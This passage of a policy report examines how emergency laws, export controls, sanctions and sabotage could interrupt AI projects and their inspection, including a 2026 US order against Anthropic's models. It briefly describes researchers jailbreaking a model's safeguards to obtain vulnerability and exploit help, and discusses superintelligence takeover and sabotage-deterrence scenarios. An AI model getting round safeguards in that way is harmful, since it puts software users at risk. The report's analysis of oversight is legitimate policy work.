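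To control a site throughout the hypothetical three-month training run, ministers would need three sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses. This is much closer scrutiny than an American emergency receives, which needs renewing only once a year. But anything done under the regulations before they lapse remains valid. If officials lawfully copied the model's weights in the first week and Parliament rejected the regulations in the second, the chips would go back to their owner, but the Act does not require the government to delete the copy.

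The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls these powers a last resort, and ministers did not use them even in the coronavirus pandemic. The government is reviewing the Act, but changing it would need new legislation.

A British ministry might find a standing exemption more convenient. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts personal data from many of its rules, including the regulator's inspection and enforcement powers, where national security or defence requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption, although a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. The minister can do this without an emergency or a vote in Parliament. The exemption covers only personal data, which might be a small part of what an AI inspector wanted to see.

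### Mobilisation in China and Taiwan

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect in July 2010. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can decide on full or partial mobilisation. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

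Once mobilisation begins, local governments can requisition civilian resources if official reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use. A data centre fits that definition, and rented chips seem to as well, since the definition covers property that is used but not owned. It is less clear whether model weights count as materials. The armed forces submit their requests to the local government, which registers what it takes and issues a receipt. The local government must return the property afterwards and pay compensation for direct losses. The law exempts household necessities and the essentials of welfare institutions such as orphanages, but not the property of foreign-owned companies or equipment under inspection.

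Separate special measures allow the authorities to control telecommunications and information networks and to restrict people's movements. A foreign inspector could lose both remote monitoring and physical access under the same order. The authorities are supposed to end these measures promptly when they are no longer needed, but the law sets no deadline. It also provides for suspending lawsuits and arbitration that cannot proceed normally because of mobilisation, so an owner might wait a long time for a hearing.

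Mobilisation would probably matter more to a foreign inspector than to China's own regulators. The 2023 Chinese rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model used only by the army is already outside them. The civilian regulator and the armed forces also both answer to the Communist Party leadership, which can settle a dispute between them without an emergency law.

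Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act, passed in 2001, deals mainly with peacetime preparation. Ministries survey important materials and fixed facilities and plan how to use the island's technology in a war. Mobilisation starts only when the president issues an emergency decree under the constitution in response to war or another grave danger. The cabinet must approve the decree, and the president must submit it to the legislature within ten days. The decree lapses immediately if the legislature refuses to confirm it.

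A decree could put data centres or chip factories under government direction. The Readiness Act does not deal with AI oversight, so what happened to an inspector would depend on the decree's terms. The decree would have no equivalent of Britain's 30-day limit, so a legislature that had confirmed it would not automatically vote on it again each month. A blockade or missile attack could also make it hard for members to meet.

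If the peacetime surveys covered data centres, they would give Taiwan part of a baseline before any mobilisation began, which might help inspectors. However, officials would have compiled it to find equipment they could use rather than to check what the equipment was computing. The defence ministry proposed a revision of the Act that would have widened preparations, but withdrew it in 2023 after critics objected to its powers over the media and the internet.

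The table compares the six provisions.

| Law | Trigger | Likely effect on inspectors | Time limit | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | No access under the Act to the excluded system; duties continue for a model also sold to civilians | None | EU and national courts, if someone brings a case |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional public need and a justified request; police and civil protection bodies can ask afterwards | Assessment comes later; other inspection powers continue | Limited period while the assessment is completed | National authority, then the Commission if there is an objection |
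| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | Protection of national security, or any matter of national defence | The state need not apply the convention's oversight rules | None | No dedicated body; other human rights courts in some cases |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Serious emergency and an urgent need for new rules | Ministers can close a site, requisition it or suspend a right of entry | 30 days, renewable; 7 days after laying without approval | Both Houses of Parliament; courts |
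| China's National Defence Mobilisation Law | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Authorities can requisition a site, restrict travel and control networks | No fixed limit | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
| Taiwan's Readiness Act and emergency decree | War or grave danger, followed by a presidential decree | Depends on the decree; could include loss of access | No fixed limit if confirmed | Legislature, to which the president must submit the decree within 10 days |

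## How sanctions and export controls interrupt AI work and its monitoring

A government can also interrupt AI work by forbidding suppliers to support it. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad or to named parties, while sanctions ban dealings with a named country, company or person. Both bind the supplier, so the effect on an AI project depends on what outside suppliers provided: chips, maintenance, access to a cloud or a model, or auditing.

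### What a ban cuts off and how quickly

A ban on chips can stop sales the same day. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia soon warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. A ban affects buyers more slowly because the chips they already have keep running. It falls hardest on companies that buy openly, which an inspector could most easily find, because they lose their supplier while companies that use smugglers pay more and carry on.

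Export controls can stop technicians and software firms from supporting customers abroad. In October 2022 the United States gave Americans five days' notice that they would need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and ASML told its American staff to stop servicing customers there. In May 2025 the US government halted sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again about five weeks later. Data centres depend on similar support, including spare parts and security updates. Owners of smuggled chips already manage without the manufacturer's help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. A ban would probably disrupt a declared site more if it relied on the manufacturer, and the site's monitoring software might also go without updates.

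Cloud and model providers can cut off a customer within minutes, even when the machines are in the customer's own country. Researchers at the University of Oxford told British parliamentarians in 2026 that foreign cloud companies own most of the large data centres in Britain and operate them through software known as a control plane. An order to a company in Seattle could therefore stop work in London. Providers can also see some of what their customers do. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A customer who loses the service can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without a provider monitoring its use.

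Sanctions can also ban auditing. In June 2022 the European Union forbade its companies to audit firms established in Russia, allowing about a month to finish existing work, and in December it added technical testing and analysis to the banned services. EU governments were not thinking of AI, but a paid safety test of a model seems to fit that description. Such a ban harms oversight more than a ban on chips or maintenance does, because it removes the auditor without slowing the training run.

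### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest case of a government cutting off access to AI models is the American order against Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

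Lutnick's private letter was based on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials usually send this kind of letter, called an is-informed letter, to stop a chip company supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

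The facts behind the order are still in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every model it tested, including a free Chinese one, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it badly wanted its products back on sale.

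Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later gave a different account. He said Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model that the government knew someone had jailbroken, and was under export controls within two hours. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

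One weakness in the order's legal basis was that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the lawsuit may never settle whether the department had that power.

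British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers were among those who lost access to Fable 5 without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph it had "zero chance" of getting one. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the ban made it harder to find and repair software flaws.

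On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. The first organisations to regain access to the model were all American. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How the order affected foreign evaluators

The first letter, as reported, did not exempt foreign safety testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says non-American AI safety institutes were among those affected. It adds that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost the offer within days.

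The damage to testing was probably limited, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. No public account describes a foreign evaluation that stopped halfway. But Anthropic changed the model's defences during the ban, adding a filter that, it said, blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards, but the British testers would have needed a licence to do so lawfully. Anthropic's American employees could apparently keep using both models internally. The order therefore stopped public use and foreign testing, but did not require Anthropic to stop developing the models.

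American officials had more access after the dispute than before it. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted from Reuters. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power. These commitments improve the US government's oversight, but they are less useful to anyone who wants a check that does not depend on that government.

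Foreign evaluators had further trouble in September, when no export control was in force. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations did get it. The EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5. Anthropic did not explain why. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so this may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a worrying precedent and said the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart, which would mean that testing is moving towards the weaker of the two.

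Similar controls could return. *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, published by The Information on 19 October, carried an interview with Michael, who is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force and handles its relations with AI developers. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he added that people could count on the president to act urgently if there were "a real issue". He did not announce a new control or name a company.

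A threat to use export controls on companies that do not cooperate is much broader than a warning about dangerous models. The Cato Institute objects that officials have published no criteria for such action and no route of appeal. It also says that companies cannot go to court, which Legion's lawsuit shows is an exaggeration. But the export control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on challenging federal agencies, so a company generally has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Anthropic already had some experience of challenging the government in court. One court had struck down one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations of the company in August, and another had upheld the second in September, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

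### When a supplier cuts off its own customer

A case from 2025 shows that how a supplier interprets sanctions can matter as much as the law. In May 2025, AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after Trump imposed sanctions on him, and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It did not deny that Khan had been disconnected, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Both accounts could be true if Khan lost his account while the court kept its contract, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

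Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, came under EU sanctions on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft blocked its email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the licences, that Microsoft had given it no warning, and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. It restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

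Neither case involved AI training, but both are relevant because an AI inspectorate also needs email, file storage and payment services. If an international inspectorate kept its chip inventory and its correspondence with developers on an American cloud, sanctions on its director could make the provider close the director's account. The provider's lawyers, out of caution, might have all the inspectorate's accounts closed. The inspectors would still be allowed to visit the data centres, but they could not look up what they had found there last time. An offline copy of the inventory would prevent the most serious loss and cost very little.

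Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers in April 2025, shortly before AP's report about Khan's account. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the company pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. The pledge may deter a casual order, but it would not keep the services running during the case unless a judge suspended the order.

### Whether controls hide AI work or shrink it

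Critics of export controls argue that they drive AI work out of sight, because buyers who cannot get chips legally turn to smugglers or to their own country's factories. Supporters reply that a country with fewer chips has less AI work for anyone to worry about. Both effects are real, and a little arithmetic shows when one outweighs the other. If T is the number of AI chips in a country and h is the share doing work that no outside body can observe, then:

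unmonitored chips = h × T

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country would have a million chips without export controls, 300,000 of them unmonitored, and that controls raise the unmonitored share from 30 to 90 per cent. The controls would then reduce the number of unmonitored chips only if they left the country with fewer than about 333,000 chips in total. They would therefore have to keep out about two-thirds of the chips to stop the unmonitored number from rising.

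China is a simpler case at the moment, because no outside body inspects AI work there. The unmonitored share is close to 100 per cent with or without controls, so every chip the controls keep out reduces unmonitored work. The critics' argument would be much stronger if China agreed to inspections, since smuggled chips would be missing from the baseline from the first day and their owners would have good reason not to declare them.

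Estimates of smuggling are rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If one buyer had all 140,000, they would be enough for seven of the hypothetical 20,000-chip training runs described earlier, though in practice many buyers share them. The estimate is now old, and Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Nvidia processors were still reaching Chinese buyers through alleged smuggling networks in South-East Asia.

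Chinese factories may already matter more than smugglers to foreign monitoring of AI chips. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of one model alone in 2026. Huawei may miss that target, and these chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. But a foreign inspector has no sales record for a chip that a Chinese company designed, made and installed in China, whereas a legally exported Nvidia chip would at least have a serial number and a named first buyer.

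Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, apparently without breaking American law. A site like this is much easier to watch than one in China. The local government knows where it is, the operator knows who is renting, and an American supplier may have staff who visit. An American ban on these rentals would leave Chinese developers with less computing power, but it would also end the work that outsiders can most easily observe.

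American policy now seems to be moving that way. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed a hurried patch in June 2026 to a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries. In November a UBS analyst wrote that Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres and that Beijing had warned of countermeasures, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). This evidence is thin because it comes from one analyst's note on a site that mostly reposts other people's material. A less drastic rule could let the rentals continue if the operator keeps logs and admits inspectors. Renters who refused monitoring would then have access to fewer chips.

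Taiwan plans to act earlier in the supply chain. Its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg in October that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, Asianet Newsable reported. He gave no date. Unlicensed shipments to China would become a crime under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. Because so many AI servers contain Taiwanese parts or come from Taiwanese assemblers, prosecutors there could reach middlemen whom American officials cannot. Licence applications would also record who was buying what, which an inspectorate could use to build a baseline. The rule would not address chips that reach a lawful buyer in, say, Malaysia and later go missing.

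On balance, chip controls probably reduce unmonitored AI work in China for now. The argument for restricting the rental of chips abroad is weaker, because some of the work would move to places where nobody can inspect it. Controls on models are harder to defend on these grounds, since users can download an open-weight substitute. RUSI warns that sudden cut-offs may push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

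### China's counter-measures

China can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and equipment manufacturers need. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China has suspended some of its restrictions under a trade truce with the United States but kept others in force.

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
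|---|---|---|
| Licences introduced in April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls announced in October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, battery and graphite materials, and some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the United States from December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though exporters still need licences |
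| Ban on sales to the American military from December 2024 | Goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

China's October 2025 controls would matter most to AI. Under them, officials were to decide case by case whether to supply rare earths for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses. Applicants would have had to explain what the material was for, and Beijing would have learned a good deal about other countries' chip production. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended these rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

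Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says that the April 2025 licences were never part of the pause. Later in November, China separately extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had only paused restrictions aimed at the United States and had not dismantled its system of export controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By then Washington had announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on China, and a Chinese spokesman had reserved the right to respond.

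A mineral ban would act much more slowly than the order against Anthropic. Manufacturers hold stocks, some can buy through other countries, and a data centre that is already running needs hardly any new gallium. The ban would eventually slow the supply of chips and spare parts to both monitored and unmonitored sites. The more immediate danger to oversight is political, because if the two governments agreed to let inspectors into each other's data centres as part of a trade truce, a quarrel over tariffs could end the inspections. A truce that lasts two months at a time would also be too short for inspectors to observe even the hypothetical training run from start to finish.

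### How a licence could exempt inspectors

Sanctions law already has a way to protect work that governments do not want to stop. A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions carry out a defined activity without applying. Governments use these licences to let aid agencies deliver food and medicine in countries under sanctions, and in December 2022 the UN Security Council created a similar exemption from its asset freezes. A specific licence, by contrast, requires an application and an official's decision, which can take months.

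American sanctions on Iran have long allowed the official business of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and American export rules have an exception for equipment that the agency needs for its nuclear safeguards inspections. No equivalent exists for AI, partly because there is no international AI inspectorate to exempt. A government could start by exempting evaluators it already works with, such as allied countries' AI safety institutes.

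To be useful, an AI exemption would have to take effect on the same day as the ban. The trusted partners in June waited two weeks for theirs, and the exemption did not cover Fable 5. It would also have to cover everything the job requires:

- access to the model and its safeguards, including access by foreign staff inside the sanctioning country;
- access to logs, and permission to take test results home;
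- monitoring equipment, spare parts and software updates;
- travel, insurance and payments.

The staff clause matters because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as sending it abroad, even if both people are in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule to avoid disrupting American business. A future government could grant a similar exemption to evaluators alone. Payments also need an explicit clause, because banks often refuse lawful transfers to countries under sanctions for fear of breaking the rules by mistake. Even a permitted visit can fail if inspectors can't get a flight or a visa. Russia claimed in 2022 that sanctions were keeping its arms inspectors from travelling to the United States.

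A spy could pose as an evaluator. A licence could remove much of this risk by naming the eligible organisations, requiring them to vet their staff, and keeping the tests on the developer's premises or on secure machines, so that nobody can take the weights away. Some risk would remain, because an evaluator who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards would still have that knowledge after returning home. Governments might reasonably give evaluators from close allies wider access than inspectors from a rival, who could be limited to counting chips and checking logs.

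An exemption lifts only the issuing government's ban. It cannot stop the other government from expelling inspectors in retaliation, and, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed, it does not oblige a developer to let anyone in. RUSI also points out that there is no agreed definition of adequate access for evaluators; the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could name the evaluators, describe their access and require notice before either government withdrew it. It would still depend on the two governments staying on good terms, so it would protect Britain from a hasty American order far better than it would protect American inspectors in China.

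## Sabotage of AI projects and its effect on inspection

A government that cannot stop a rival's AI project with sanctions might try to damage it with a cyber or physical attack, usually in secret. Predictions of what would follow are based on strategic argument, a few tabletop exercises and a well-studied attack on an Iranian nuclear plant.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction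 (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that the only state with superintelligence could use superhuman AI scientists to develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. They would therefore have strong reasons to interfere. They would also be able to, because frontier training needs huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, and most developers have weak security.

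In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend these premises and say that an "intelligence recursion" should trigger sabotage. In an intelligence recursion, a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers.

A state's threatened response would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step.

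Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it does not have to rely on spies to decide whether an attack is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They doubt that governments will build such a system without a strong reason, and think fear of sabotage would be one. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation.

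*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would put a similar threat in writing. It allows "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. It specifies when such actions are acceptable, partly to make them harder to misuse.

### Whether a state would know when to act

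In April 2025, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published an early critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that AI development has no moment as easy to recognise as a nuclear launch. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, and no single step would seem to justify an attack.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also gain abilities after its main training ends. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge both from a distance, and may already face this problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents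 are now so important to AI engineering that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the most detailed case about detection. It criticises a plan by Hendrycks, and was published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold thinks they may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

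Observers might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or they might miss a new algorithm and do nothing while China took a decisive lead. If each government knew the other might attack by mistake, it would also be tempted to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. One weakness of the power grid comparison is that the whole world would notice a national blackout, whereas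 a recursion could take place inside a data centre without any rival noticing.

Inspections could close much of that gap, but MIRI's critique argues that using the threat of attack to obtain them is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, yet it is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, such as infrastructure unrelated to AI. The rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail, and any records it did hand over would need very careful checking.

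### How long sabotage delays a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined developer. Developers monitor a model's performance and save copies during training, so they can return to the last sound copy and resume. The length of the delay depends heavily on how soon they notice the damage. In the hypothetical three-month training run described earlier, a developer that noticed after a week would lose about 8 per cent of its work. If it noticed only at the end and could not tell when the damage began, it might lose all three months.

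Abecassis had taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He acknowledged that the sample was small. The results of such games also depend on their designers' assumptions about how fast a project recovers.

The best real-world evidence comes from Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Analysts have never agreed on how long it delayed Iran.

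| Source | Estimate of Stuxnet's effect |
|---|---|
| A German consultant who was among the first to analyse the code, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Computer Virus Delayed Iran's Nuclear Program* | Set the nuclear programme back two years |
| Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* | Overall effect hard to assess; failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have achieved a more limited aim for a while |
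| A report by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times | Slowed the plant's expansion in 2010, but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium |
| Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* | Evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive; the attack may even have been of net benefit to Iran |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A plant can lose hundreds of centrifuges and still enrich more uranium if the others run well, so Stuxnet could have damaged many machines without delaying the stockpile. Barzashka relied on international inspectors' records. Over one three-month period, they showed the number of working centrifuges falling by more than 300 while the number being installed rose by almost twice as many, according to a passage quoted in The Daily Dot. She concluded that Stuxnet had not hindered Iran's ability to install and operate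 new machines. The two-year estimate dates from soon after Stuxnet was discovered, when much less evidence was available.

Estimates for an AI project would vary for the same reason. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage destroyed 11 per cent of the hypothetical training run's 20,000 chips at the start, and the other 17,800 worked normally, the run would take about 101 days instead of 90. A saboteur who claimed to have destroyed 2,200 expensive chips and a developer who reported losing eleven days would both be telling the truth. In practice, the developer would probably lose more time looking for the cause.

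Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might keep developing AI despite threats. They argue that threats would still be worthwhile, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protection and might choose less risky ways of developing AI. That would be a benefit, but a much smaller one than preventing superintelligence.

### Retaliation and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a government may not know who sabotaged its project, and so cannot punish the culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by stopping the project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. Their reply seems to conflict with an earlier opinion piece in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which the scheme's proponents wrote that rival projects "will provoke retaliation". By "retaliation", they may have meant sabotage.

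Anonymity causes a different problem for MAIM, however. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first, milder attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage that looks like a broken cooling system cannot send that signal, so the attacker would have to reveal its involvement, at least privately, and the victim could then retaliate.

A nuclear attacker has to fear a second strike, meaning retaliation by the forces that survive its attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula for the value of victory, V, at which a nuclear first strike would be just worth attempting:

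V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the first strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage to the attacker if it does not, and I is the attacker's upfront cost. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the required value of victory from 102 to 1,002. Fear of a second strike therefore makes waiting more attractive. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, lacks this restraint because the loser would be too weak to hit back. MAIM is meant to impose a penalty earlier, while the rival can still act.

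Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that attacking an American AI project was more dangerous than accepting an American lead in AI. Better protection for AI projects could increase this risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states will be able to threaten them only with missiles.

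*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American research institute RAND, argues that threats of sabotage might also fail because a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well take the risk. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the commentary also calls the threats "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. In their view, poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and agreed steps and regular talks would be safer than improvised attacks. That is a fair defence of the talks, but governments could hold them without threatening sabotage.

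Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) put rough probabilities on the argument. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down after such a delay. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The figures are one person's judgement, and raising each by ten points would increase the result to 39 per cent.

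Several writers have since looked for alternatives to threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how American policymakers could convince adversaries that the United States would not use a decisive AI advantage against them, which might be enough to avert a preventive war. Delaney had already noted the main difficulty, which is that a state cannot easily make a commitment now that would still bind it once nobody could resist it. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) instead recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

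Resilience could also help inspectors, since an owner whose project could survive an attack would risk less by showing it to outsiders. But Hendrycks and Khoja are wary of resilience because protection against sabotage might look to the other side just like preparation to race.

### Why sabotage may stop monitored work first

An attacker can only target a project it knows about. Declared sites have known locations, so sabotage is likely to stop monitored work more often than hidden work. This selection effect would leave hidden projects as a larger share of those that survive.

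Suppose a country has two AI projects, one declared and one hidden. A rival knows where the declared project is and has a 20 per cent chance of finding the hidden one. It attacks every project it finds, and each attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. The declared project therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped, compared with 10 per cent for the hidden one.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
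|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 0.5 × 0.9 | 45% |
| Only the hidden project continues | 0.5 × 0.9 | 45% |
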